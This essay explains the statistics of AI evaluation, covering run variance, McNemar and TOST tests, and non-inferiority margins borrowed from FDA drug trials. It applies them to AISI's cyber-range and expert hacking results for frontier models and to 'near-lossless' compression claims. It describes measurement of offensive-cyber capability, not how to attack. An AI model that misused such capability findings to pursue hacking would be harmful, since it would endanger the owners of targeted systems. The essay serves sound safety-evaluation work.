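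The reported spread of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points is the gap between the best and worst of ten runs, so it overstates the error in a typical run. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, so two runs by the same agent typically differ by about 2 points. That is still enough to produce many of the small improvements developers announce.

At temperature zero, one combination using Qwen3-32B still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Rounding in parallel calculations and how a server groups requests can change which token ranks highest, and each later token depends on the earlier ones. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then chose different words for its next step. One run searched a single file and ended with a broken patch, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. With one agent, the median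 position of the first difference was token 5 at the normal setting and only token 56 at zero. The agent's average score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so temperature zero changed what the test measured without making it repeatable.

The number of runs per agent needed for 80% power at the 5% level is

N = 2 × (2.8/Δ)² × s²

Δ is the true difference in percentage points, s is the standard deviation between runs, and 2.8 is the sum of the conventional values 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes 9 runs at the median s of 1.5, 2 runs for the most stable combination in the study, and 13 for the least stable.

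Those nine runs repeat the same 500 tasks, so they can establish a difference on SWE-bench Verified but not on software repair in general. In the study, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one of the agent programs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which implies a ρ of about 0.5. Its ten-run average is accurate to within about 0.9 points as a score on these 500 tasks. As an estimate for similar tasks, it is accurate only to within about 3 points, and further runs would barely narrow that margin.

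*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, instructions or stored notes without changing the model. In nine papers on such methods, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from those papers, none of which included an estimate of variance. They then ran seven methods repeatedly, with over 2.1 million test attempts, to find out how many runs are needed to establish a 3.4-point lead.

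| Benchmark | Runs per method to detect 3.4 points |
|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 |
| OfficeQA | 10 |
| ALFWorld | 19 |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 |

A run here includes producing a new version of the agent as well as testing it, so the counts don't transfer directly to a comparison of two finished models. But they do show that the number of runs needed varies by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, comparing four methods with one run each identifies the best 33% of the time, versus 25% by guessing. Detecting a 1.2-point lead there would take 181 runs per method.

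Zeng and colleagues also investigated gains that were far too large to be luck. In many cases, adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions reproduced most of the gain, typically because the scoring program accepted only one answer format and the sentence told the agent to use it. After they repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Such a flaw raises the score on most tasks, so testing more tasks with the same flaw would have made the false gain look more certain.

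### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy selection raises both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference between them. The variance of the difference is

Var(difference) = Var₁ + Var₂ − 2 × Cov

The covariance, Cov, is large when the same tasks are hard for both models. Analysts who treat the two averages as though they came from separate sets of tasks omit this term and usually get a margin of error that is too wide.

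For one attempt per model at each task, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the tasks that both models solved or both failed, because those tasks don't favour either model. If the models are equally good, each remaining task is like a fair coin toss that decides which of them was the one to succeed. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the test in its approximate form:

χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

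Here a is the number of tasks that only the first model solved, and b is the number that only the second solved. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Both solve 45, only the first solves another 15, only the second solves another 5, and neither solves the remaining 35. The first model has a pass rate of 60% and the second has 50%. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 81/20 = 4.05 and a p-value of 0.04. Fisher's test on 60 of 100 against 50 of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.2, because it does not use the pairing of results by task. In this example, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 7.0 points to 4.4, and an unpaired comparison would need about 260 tasks per model to reach the same standard error.

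When only a few tasks separate the models, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. Five tasks that all favour one model give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03, so the models must differ on at least six tasks for the result to be significant.

Several attempts per task make the comparison more informative, but the analyst must then use one difference per task, not one per attempt. The simplest method counts the tasks on which each model had the higher pass rate and applies McNemar's formula to those counts. Milletarì and Kundu publish figures for a language model before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. On 101 consulting tasks, its average pass rate rose from 45.7% to 54.5%. Combining the two standard errors as though the two versions had been tested on different tasks gives a p-value of about 0.08. But the pass rate rose on 57 tasks, fell on 30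 and stayed the same on 14, and McNemar's formula gives a p-value of 0.005 for the 57 rises and 30 falls.

Pairing takes no extra work if the evaluator gives both models the same tasks anyway. It saves the fewest trials when the models have different strengths, since one model's result on a task then does little to predict the other's. It saves none on a single cyber range such as The Last Ones, because Mythos Preview's fourth attempt has no special connection with GPT-5.5's fourth attempt. McNemar's test doesn't apply there, so the comparison needs the unpaired tests.

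### AISI's expert tasks

AISI's capture-the-flag suite is a sample of tasks, and each model gets five attempts per task on its hardest level, Expert. The Decoder reported averages from those attempts of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives earlier AISI results of 66.7% plus or minus 15.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 52.4% plus or minus 19.2 points for GPT-5.4.

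These figures show that the sample was 21 expert tasks. The system card also reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and that GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%. Those percentages equal 19 and 15 of 21 tasks, and their published margins match 95% intervals calculated across 21 tasks. Five attempts at each task make 105 per model, so the success rates of 71.4% and 68.6% across all attempts correspond to 75 and 72 successes.

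Treating the 105 attempts as independent would have reduced GPT-5.5's margin of error from 15.9 points to 9. The wider margin is the right one for a claim about expert tasks in general. It implies a ρ of about 0.5, which means the 105 attempts provide as much information as about 35 independent ones.

The later gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is three successes, or 2.9 points. If Mythos's results varied across tasks about as much as GPT-5.5's, the unpaired margin of error for the difference is about 22 points. A paired analysis would narrow that margin, but outsiders can't do one unless AISI publishes the pass rate for each task. Even if exactly the same tasks were hard for both models, random variation between attempts at the same task would leave a margin of about 9 points, three times the gap.

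To detect a true difference of 2.9 points on these 21 tasks, an evaluator would need about 100 attempts per task by each model. To detect it for expert tasks in general, with five attempts per task, an evaluator would need about 440 tasks if the same ones were hard for both models, and about 2,700 if a task's difficulty for one model were unrelated to its difficulty for the other. No evaluator has that many expert hacking tasks, and a difference of that size would hardly change a decision about safeguards.

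Mythos Preview's reported score has changed by more than the gap. In April, AISI reported that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which would be 77 of 105. The later score of 68.6% is five successes fewer. The Decoder gives only the later score, and AISI's May report doesn't discuss the change, so the reason is unknown.

A switch to the newer Mythos checkpoint probably doesn't explain the change in score. The newer checkpoint got stronger results, but The Decoder's article still gives the older checkpoint's 3 of 10 on The Last Ones and says that no model had solved Cooling Tower. AISI may have run new attempts, rescored old ones or changed some tasks. If it ran 105 new attempts at the same tasks, chance alone would move the score by at least this much about 30% of the time.

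GPT-5.5's score moved by the same amount in the other direction, from 70 successes in OpenAI's system card to 75 in The Decoder's report. AISI had access to two versions of GPT-5.5, one of which refused fewer cyber requests, so the scores may come from different versions. The system card also reports 1 success in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, while AISI's own reports give 2 and then 3. Neither ranking on the expert tasks is reliable, since the earlier pair of scores puts Mythos 6.7 points ahead and the later pair puts GPT-5.5 2.9 points ahead.

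### Six long tasks behind a time horizon

AISI also uses its shorter hacking tasks to estimate time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI estimates this by fitting a curve of success against task length, and its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. It then tracks how fast the horizon grows from one leading model to the next. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate.

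The estimates for the newest models depend on six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five in every attempt, and also the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens. More attempts at these tasks would add almost no information, because the results vary little from one attempt to the next.

But six tasks are a small sample of long hacking tasks. If AISI had drawn them at random, six solved out of six would give a one-sided 95% lower limit of 61% for the model's average success on such tasks. Showing that the average is at least 80%, the level that defines the horizon, would take 14 tasks without a failure. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the data also can't show where success begins to decline.

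AISI calculates its margins of error by resampling its own results 1,000 times, choosing tasks first and then runs within each task. This method accounts for the difference between tasks and attempts, and it produces very wide upper margins for the newest models. But resampling can only reuse the tasks in the suite, and AISI acknowledges that a larger set of long tasks could raise or lower the estimates. AISI also found that the February doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model, but the check doesn't test how much it depends on the choice of tasks.

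A broader sample did separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic released to partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Many of the tests first used to compare the models were too easy to separate them, and newer, harder tests showed the gap.

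The number of tasks in such an index can overstate its breadth. ExploitBench, one of the newer tests, contains 41 vulnerabilities, all in the same JavaScript engine. For a claim about software in general, they form a cluster, as repeated attempts at one task do. Epoch AI limits its firmest conclusion to exploit development, the skill of turning a known weakness into a working attack. It leaves open how much better Mythos Preview is at finding weaknesses, because the available benchmarks for that skill no longer separate the best models.

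## Showing that two models are equally capable

The Decoder's claim that GPT-5.5 "matches" Mythos Preview rests partly on their results at The Last Ones, where GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. These counts are no evidence that the models differ, but they are also very weak evidence that the models are equal, because ten attempts each would usually miss even a large difference.

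If two models each make ten attempts, Fisher's test finds no significant difference about 99% of the time when the models are equal, and 88% of the time when their true success rates are 60% and 30%. Someone who knows only that the test found no significant difference should therefore raise the odds that the models are equal, rather than that far apart, by a factor of about 1.1.

Treating "no significant difference" as equality also makes it easier to call two models equal by running a smaller test. With three attempts per model, no result can be significant, so any two models would count as equal. Very large tests have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, notes that with its more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter would differ significantly from chance.

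### Two one-sided tests

To claim that two models are equally capable, an evaluator needs a margin, the largest difference in success probability that is too small to matter. The evaluator has to choose it before testing, based on how a difference would affect harm. The two models are equivalent if their success probabilities differ by less than the margin.

The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Donald Schuirmann described it in a 1987 paper on whether two preparations of a drug deliver the same amount to the bloodstream, and compared it with the "power approach", which accepted equality when a test with adequate power found no difference. Daniël Lakens's *Equivalence Tests* (2017) is a psychologist's practical guide to the procedure, written for other psychologists.

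TOST starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least the margin and asks whether the data contradict it. Let d be Mythos's success probability minus GPT-5.5's, and let δ be the margin. The two null hypotheses are

H₀₁: d ≤ −δ (GPT-5.5 is better by at least the margin)

H₀₂: d ≥ +δ (Mythos is better by at least the margin)

The evaluator tests each of the two null hypotheses at the 5% level and declares the models equivalent only after rejecting both. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) states the same rule as a requirement that the larger of the two p-values be below 0.05.

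The risk of a false claim of equivalence is no higher with two tests than with one. If the models are not equivalent, exactly one of the null hypotheses is true, since d can't be both far below zero and far above it. A false claim requires rejecting that true hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Two models pass TOST at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for d lies between −δ and +δ. Rejecting H₀₁ means the one-sided 95% lower limit for d is above −δ, and rejecting H₀₂ means the one-sided 95% upper limit is below +δ. Each limit leaves 5% outside, so together they form a 90% interval.

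### What 3 of 10 against 2 of 10 can show

The observed difference is 10 points, and its standard error under the normal approximation is √(0.3 × 0.7/10 + 0.2 × 0.8/10), or 19.2 points. Each of the two test statistics is the distance from 10 points to one edge of the margin, divided by 19.2.

| Margin | p-value against "GPT-5.5 is better by the margin" | p-value against "Mythos is better by the margin" | Equivalent? |
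|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.15 | 0.50 | No |
| 20 points | 0.06 | 0.30 | No |
| 30 points | 0.02 | 0.15 | No |
| 40 points | 0.005 | 0.06 | No |
| 45 points | 0.002 | 0.03 | Yes |

The smallest margin that passes is 42 points. Newcombe's 90% interval, which suits small samples better, runs from −21 to +39 points, so a margin of just over 39 points would pass by that method. Either way, "matches" is justified only if you consider a gap of about 40 points unimportant, such as the gap between a model that captures the network 50% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time.

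In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score the older Mythos checkpoint got in April. The 90% interval for the difference between two such scores is −31 to +31 points. With ten attempts per model, no result can pass an equivalence test with a 20-point margin, even if both models succeed every time or both fail every time.

AISI's expert hacking tasks, where GPT-5.5 led by 2.9 points, are much better evidence that the models are similarly capable, although the tasks are self-contained puzzles and don't involve capturing a network. Under the assumptions used earlier to calculate the 95% margins of error for that lead, the 90% interval is roughly −16 to +21 points for expert tasks in general. It could be as narrow as −5 to +10 points for the 21 tasks in the suite.

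### How many attempts equality takes

If both models have the same true success probability p, the number of attempts per model for 80% power is about

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

The 1.645 comes from testing each side at the 5% level. The 1.282 corresponds to a 10% chance of failing each test, because the evaluator has to pass both and the total chance of failure is limited to 20%. For p = 30% and δ = 10 points, the formula gives 0.42 × 8.56/0.01, or 360 attempts per model.

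| Margin | Attempts per model, both succeeding 30% of the time | Cost for two models at $168 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,439 | $484,000 |
| 10 points | 360 | $121,000 |
| 15 points | 160 | $54,000 |
| 20 points | 90 | $30,000 |
| 30 points | 40 | $13,000 |

The costs are based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy. Halving the margin quadruples the number of attempts needed, as it does for a test of difference.

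These figures assume that the models are exactly equal, which is the easiest case. If one model succeeds 30% of the time and the other 25%, they are still equivalent at a margin of 10 points, but distinguishing a true gap of 5 points from one of 10 takes about 980 attempts per model. The number of attempts needed grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin.

An evaluator who is limited to 40 attempts per model should therefore say that the test can establish equivalence only to within 30 points. That might be enough for choosing which of two models to study first, but few people would accept it as a reason to give both the same safeguards.

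### When both models always succeed

On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The normal approximation is useless here because it gives a zero-width confidence interval for the difference, which would pass an equivalence test at any margin.

An exact calculation shows that the results are compatible with a gap of about 24 points between the models. If GPT-6.2 Astra never failed and GPT-6 Astra had a 76% chance of success on each attempt, GPT-6 Astra would still complete eleven attempts in a row 5% of the time. If GPT-6 Astra is the one that never fails, the gap could be about 22 points. Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference is similar, at −24 to +26 points. The 90% interval runs from −18 to +20, but it relies on Wilson limits, which are too optimistic this close to 100%. A cautious evaluator would therefore claim equivalence only within about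 25 points.

Longer perfect records would quickly narrow the possible gap between the models. If each model succeeded in 29 attempts out of 29, the gap would be below 10 points, and 59 out of 59 would put it below 5. Both numbers are far below the 360 attempts needed at a success rate of 30%, because the results of a model that nearly always succeeds vary little. But a single failure by either model would break the perfect record. Two models that each succeed 98% of the time would both succeed in all 29 attempts in only 31% of such tests.

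Equal success rates at the ceiling can also hide large differences in time and cost. At each model's median cost, $4,300 would buy an attacker about 25 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra and 10 with GPT-6 Astra. The two models tied partly because the budget was generous. With a limit of 16 hours per attempt, just above GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, that model would have succeeded in at least six of twelve attempts, and the much slower GPT-6 Astra in at most five of eleven.

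Evaluators can use a token limit to keep a test informative. AISI keeps its limit on the shorter hacking tasks partly because models would otherwise succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizons. With the limit, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also score differently on the six longest tasks, where they would otherwise tie.

A tie means more if the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. Zero Energy does, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes Sol as the control model. Without that control, two perfect records might show only that the network was easy.

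*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applies TOST to all 28 pairs among eight models at the ceiling, using 62 questions and a preset margin of 5 points, with 3 and 7 points as checks. A claim that all eight are equivalent needs no correction for the number of tests, because every pair must pass and each additional pair makes a false claim less likely. A correction is needed if someone claims equivalence only for the pairs that pass.

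### "Near-lossless" compressed models

Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and then describe the result as "near-lossless", meaning about as capable as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 17 such claims from research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. One did not meet the inclusion rule, leaving 16.

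None of the 16 sources stated an equivalence margin in advance. Ten claimed equal capability only in words such as "negligible", and the other six gave only measured results. None released the per-question results for the tasks in its claim, so no reader could run an equivalence test.

Singh could still ask whether each evaluation was large enough. The compressed model and the original answer the same questions, so the relevant test is paired. Its precision depends on the disagreement rate, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. For a margin m and a disagreement rate c, the formula is

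n = c × (1.645 + 0.842)² / m²

The disagreement rates come from 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The table gives the number of questions needed for a margin of 2 points at each benchmark's median disagreement rate.

| Benchmark | Disagreement rate | Questions, paired test | Questions if pairing is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 7,233 |
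| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 2,671 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 7,727 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,722 |

GPQA is harder for the models than MMLU, but the comparison needs only about a third as many questions on GPQA because compression changes fewer of the answers there. With a margin of 1 point, the comparison would take 8,656 questions on MMLU.

These counts are somewhat too low for the stated 80% power. The 0.842 in the formula gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing, but if the models are equal, both tests pass only about 60% of the time. Using 1.282 instead, as in the calculation for cyber ranges, raises every count by 39%, to about 3,000 for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA.

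By Singh's thresholds, 10 of the 16 evaluations had enough questions for a 2-point margin. Five sources did not give the information needed to judge. The remaining evaluation, from the paper that introduced the GPTQ compression method, used 1,838 questions when it needed 2,010. That requirement assumes a disagreement rate of 13.0%, however, and 1,838 questions would have been enough at any rate below 11.9%. If the requirements were 39% higher, other evaluations might also have too few questions.

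Having enough questions does not guarantee passing the test, and none of the 16 claims has passed it. Singh does not call any of them false, and says several are very probably correct. The public comparisons, which do have per-question results, give some idea of what testing the claims would find.

| Comparisons | Number | Equivalent within 2 points | Significantly different | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
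| Community compressions of 2023-era models | 1,398 | 4.9% | 26.5% | 69.2% |
| Newer compressions by one vendor | 309 | 17.2% | 6.1% | 77.7% |

Most of these evaluations were too small to show either that the models differed or that they were equivalent. The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because eleven comparisons were both equivalent and significantly different. In those cases, the data were precise enough to show a real difference smaller than the margin.

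Two models with equal average scores can also answer individual questions differently. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had the same score as the original, but in 128 of those the two still disagreed on individual questions. Two models with the same average on a suite of hacking tasks may also be capable of different attacks, which matters to the owner of a system that only one of them can break into. Results from a single cyber range can't be paired, so an evaluator using one needs the larger number of trials that an unpaired comparison requires.

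### Margins chosen after the results

Any set of results passes TOST if the margin is wide enough, so an evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always declare equivalence.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much the choice of margin matters. It compares language models that differ in how they route text among specialised subnetworks, measuring each by its loss, or prediction error. With a margin of 0.02, 5 of 10 pairs are equivalent, and with 0.03 all 10 are. The paper also includes a control model with a different type of router. Its loss is lower than that of the best of the other models by 0.025 to 0.041 (90% interval). The control fails the equivalence test at 0.03, as it should, but it would pass at 0.05, the widest margin the paper uses.

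The verdicts in the compression audit changed for a similar reason. At one stage Singh set each source's margin to the largest accuracy loss that source had reported, and the number of evaluations judged too small rose from one to five. Singh later withdrew that analysis because the losses were measured results, not limits anyone had adopted, and returned to a margin of 2 points for every source.

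Researchers who didn't set a margin in advance can still report an exclusion bound, which means the data rule out differences of that size or larger. The bound is the end of the 90% interval farther from zero, and it falls below the true difference at most 5% of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports this bound instead of a pass or fail, so the result doesn't depend on a threshold its researchers picked.

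Zhang and Yang (2026) explain the limits of such a bound in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which studies what happens when a newer language model replaces an older one as a judge of research proposals. Giving both versions the same facts changed the gap between their scores by 0.06 standard deviations, and the smallest margin that passed TOST was 0.143. Because they derived that margin from the data, they say it rules out effects of 0.143 or more, not that the facts made no difference.

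Two other results from Zhang and Yang show why the distinction matters. One effect was 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.37. Although that interval excludes zero, the result would still pass an equivalence test with a margin as small as 0.344. In a replication with 33 proposals, the smallest passing margin was 0.427, and Zhang and Yang say readers should treat that result as inconclusive.

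The 39-point figure for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is also an exclusion bound, because nobody announced a margin before the test. The results on The Last Ones rule out a Mythos Preview lead of more than about 39 points and a GPT-5.5 lead of more than about 21 points.

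## Showing that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one

A developer who wants to release a new model with its predecessor's safeguards needs only the half of the equivalence test that rules out a large increase in capability, because a new model that is worse at hacking raises no safety objection. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and drug companies use it to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one.

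### How drug trials do it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the method in the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). A company would normally compare a new drug with a placebo, but that is unethical if patients who go without an existing treatment could die or suffer lasting harm. The company therefore compares the new drug with the existing one, known as the active control. If C is the benefit of the control, T the benefit of the new drug and M the margin, the hypotheses are

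H₀: C − T ≥ M (the new drug is worse by at least the margin)

H₁: C − T < M (it is worse by less than the margin, or better)

The new drug passes if the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for C − T is below M. Only that end matters, so a drug that is worse by exactly M has a 2.5% chance of passing.

The FDA sets the margin in two steps. M1 is the whole benefit the old drug is known to have over a placebo, so a new drug that loses less than M1 still works. M2 is the part of that benefit that doctors would accept losing, and it is usually the margin the trial has to meet.

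One example is reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials of the control, streptokinase, showed that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% limit of 2.1 points. The FDA used the lower limit as M1 and required reteplase to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

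A trial called SPORTIF V had a different outcome. It compared ximelagatran with warfarin in patients whose irregular heartbeat put them at risk of strokes, and the FDA works through its margin as a ratio of risks:

1. In six earlier trials, patients on warfarin had 0.361 times as many strokes and other clots as patients on a placebo, with a 95% interval of 0.248 to 0.527.
2. At the cautious end of that interval, going without warfarin multiplies the risk by 1/0.527, or 1.898. This is M1.
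3. Ratios multiply, so keeping half of the effect means taking the square root of M1. M2 is therefore 1.378.
4. In SPORTIF V, patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times the risk of patients on warfarin, with a 95% interval of 0.91 to 2.12.

The upper limit of 2.12 is above M2, so ximelagatran failed. It is also above M1, so the trial did not show that the drug was better than a placebo. Yet the interval includes 1, so an ordinary test would have found no significant difference between the two drugs, and a company could have described them as similar on that basis. The non-inferiority test prevents this because the company has to disprove a large loss of benefit.

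After testing for non-inferiority, a trial can use the same data to test whether the new drug is better, without correcting for the second test. The FDA takes this rule from ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics. Testing in the reverse order is not acceptable if the company chose the non-inferiority margin only after failing to show that its drug was better. The 2012 CONSORT checklist for reporting non-inferiority trials also covers the margin, and YHEC (2021), a health-economics consultancy, reproduces the checklist in full.

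### Assay sensitivity and constancy

Two drugs can give similar results because both work or because neither does. A trial has assay sensitivity if it could have detected a difference of a given size. If a trial has no placebo group, its own data cannot show this, so the company has to rely on earlier trials and on running the new one well. ICH E10, a guideline on control groups that the FDA also publishes, treats these two requirements separately.

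Earlier trials of a control sometimes disagree, as they did for aspirin. Six large trials compared aspirin with a placebo in patients who had survived a heart attack. Five found fewer deaths with aspirin, but the largest found slightly more, 10.9% against 9.7% with the placebo. The pooled risk ratio was 0.86, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.08. The FDA concludes that aspirin can't be the control in a non-inferiority trial of deaths after a heart attack, because a drug that matched aspirin might still be no better than a placebo.

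The constancy assumption is that the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the earlier ones. This may not hold, because medical care changes. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of treatment failures. If 80% of untreated patients would fail, the drug lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, but if only 20% would fail, it lowers it by 5. A 20-point margin based on the first group would allow a useless drug to pass in the second. Deaths after heart attacks fell over the years, and for clot-dissolving drugs after reteplase, the FDA replaced the fixed margin in percentage points with a ratio.

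Careless work also helps a drug pass a non-inferiority trial, because missed doses and poor follow-up tend to hide real differences between drugs. A company trying to prove that its drug is better has a strong reason to avoid these problems, since they make a difference harder to show.

### The same test for two models

For a dangerous capability, success is the harmful outcome, so the difference runs the other way. Let p_new and p_old be the two success probabilities and δ the margin:

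H₀: p_new − p_old ≥ δ (the new model is more capable by at least the margin)

H₁: p_new − p_old < δ

For 80% power at the clinical standard of one-sided 2.5%, the number of attempts per model is about

n = [p_new(1 − p_new) + p_old(1 − p_old)] × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (δ − p_new + p_old)²

If both models succeed 30% of the time and the margin is 10 points, the comparison needs 0.42 × 7.85/0.01, or 330 attempts per model. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, testing both models would cost about $111,000. Accepting a 5% risk of error instead of 2.5% reduces the requirement to 260 attempts per model, while showing two-sided equivalence at the 5% level would take 360.

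The number of trials needed depends heavily on how capable the new model really is. The next table assumes that the old model succeeds 30% of the time.

| Margin | New model succeeds 25% of the time | 30% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 312 | 1,319 | No number is enough |
| 10 points | 139 | 330 | 1,374 |
| 20 points | 50 | 83 | 153 |
| 30 points | 26 | 37 | 55 |

A developer whose new model is slightly weaker than the old one can show that it is no more dangerous with relatively few attempts. If the margin is 10 points, a new model that is 5 points stronger needs four times as many attempts as one that is equal to the old model, even though 5 points is within the margin.

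AISI's counts are much too small for such margins. The table below treats the later model in each pair as the new one and uses Newcombe's intervals. The last column gives the upper end of the interval, and the new model would pass only if the margin were larger than that.

| New model | Old model | Difference in points (95% interval) | Margin must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 2 of 10 | Mythos Preview in April, 3 of 10 | −10 (−44 to +26) | 26 points |
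| GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview in April, 3 of 10 | 0 (−36 to +36) | 36 points |
| Newer Mythos checkpoint, 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview in April, 3 of 10 | +30 (−12 to +60) | 60 points |

The last row mattered in practice because Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners, as The Decoder reports. The increase between the checkpoints is not significant in a test of difference, but under the non-inferiority test the newer one could be up to 60 percentage points more likely to capture the network. April's result therefore could not replace a new evaluation.

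With ten attempts per model, it is almost impossible to show that the new model's success rate is at most 10 points higher than the old one's. If the old model succeeded three times, the new one would have to fail all ten attempts to pass, and a model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would do that in only about one in 35 sets of ten. Running more attempts with the new model alone doesn't solve the problem. The exact confidence interval for the old model's 3 successes in 10 begins at 7%, so even if the new model were known to succeed exactly 30% of the time, its success rate could be 23 points higher than the old model's.

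A very large test can show that a new model is more capable than the old one but by less than the allowed margin, which is easy to misreport. If the old model succeeded in 300 of 1,000 attempts and the new one in 350 of 1,000, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 1 to 9 percentage points. The new model would pass with a 10-point margin, but it would also be significantly more capable because the interval excludes zero. A report could accurately call it "not materially more capable" than the old model, but not "no more capable".

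### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every attempt that ran to completion. If GPT-6 Astra's true success probability is 95%, no successor can exceed it by more than 5 points, so every successor would satisfy a 10-point margin, however capable it was. The range therefore no longer has assay sensitivity for this comparison. ExploitBench has the same limitation, since GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Success counts on Zero Energy also don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster than GPT-6 Astra.

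A task that is too hard also makes models look alike. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that GPT-5.5 failed Cooling Tower when AISI first tested it, as had every other model. On Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any at the Elite level. An evaluator who had used only Elite challenges would have missed the increase.

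Both models failing a task is still more reassuring than both succeeding. If both fail hundreds of attempts, the upper limit on the new model's success probability is low, and the developer can rely on that limit without comparing the models. But the limit applies only to tasks as hard as those tested, and the new model may have improved on easier tasks that also matter.

Evaluators can check for assay sensitivity directly by running a third, weaker model in the same test, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. No ethical rule prevents this, whereas drug companies often can't use the equivalent, a placebo group. But a placebo group works well in a drug trial because the danger is that the new drug is less effective than the old one, and with AI models the danger is that the new one is more capable. Sol's failures show that Zero Energy separates weak models from strong ones, but not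 that it would separate GPT-6 Astra from a stronger model.

The check therefore needs a reference stronger than the old model. If none exists, the evaluator could give the old model an advantage, such as ten times as many tokens or a starting point deeper inside the network. If the old model's pass rate then rises by at least the margin, the test can detect an increase of that size. If the pass rate barely rises, the test would probably miss a more capable successor too.

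Running the old model again also removes most of the need for the constancy assumption, which is that the range, prompts, token budget and scoring have not changed since the old results were collected. GPT-5.5's published results on The Last Ones were 1, 2 and then 3 successes in ten attempts, and a developer could make a successor look better or worse by choosing among them. If both models make new attempts, in random order on identical copies of the network, the developer doesn't have to choose an old result for the comparison.

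### Where the margin comes from

Drug companies can measure M1 from a series of placebo trials, but no similar trials show how much additional hacking ability is acceptable. Comparing attackers who have the old model with attackers who have no AI would show how much the old model helps, but not how much more help would be tolerable. The FDA's guidance doesn't set that limit either, because it covers only a drug's effectiveness and explicitly excludes advice on using these trials to evaluate safety.

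The margin has to come from a threat model, an account of who would misuse the AI model, how, and with what consequences. The threat model could specify a success probability at which the developer must add safeguards. The counterpart of M1 is then the distance from the old model's success probability to that level, and M2 is the part of that distance that one release may use up.

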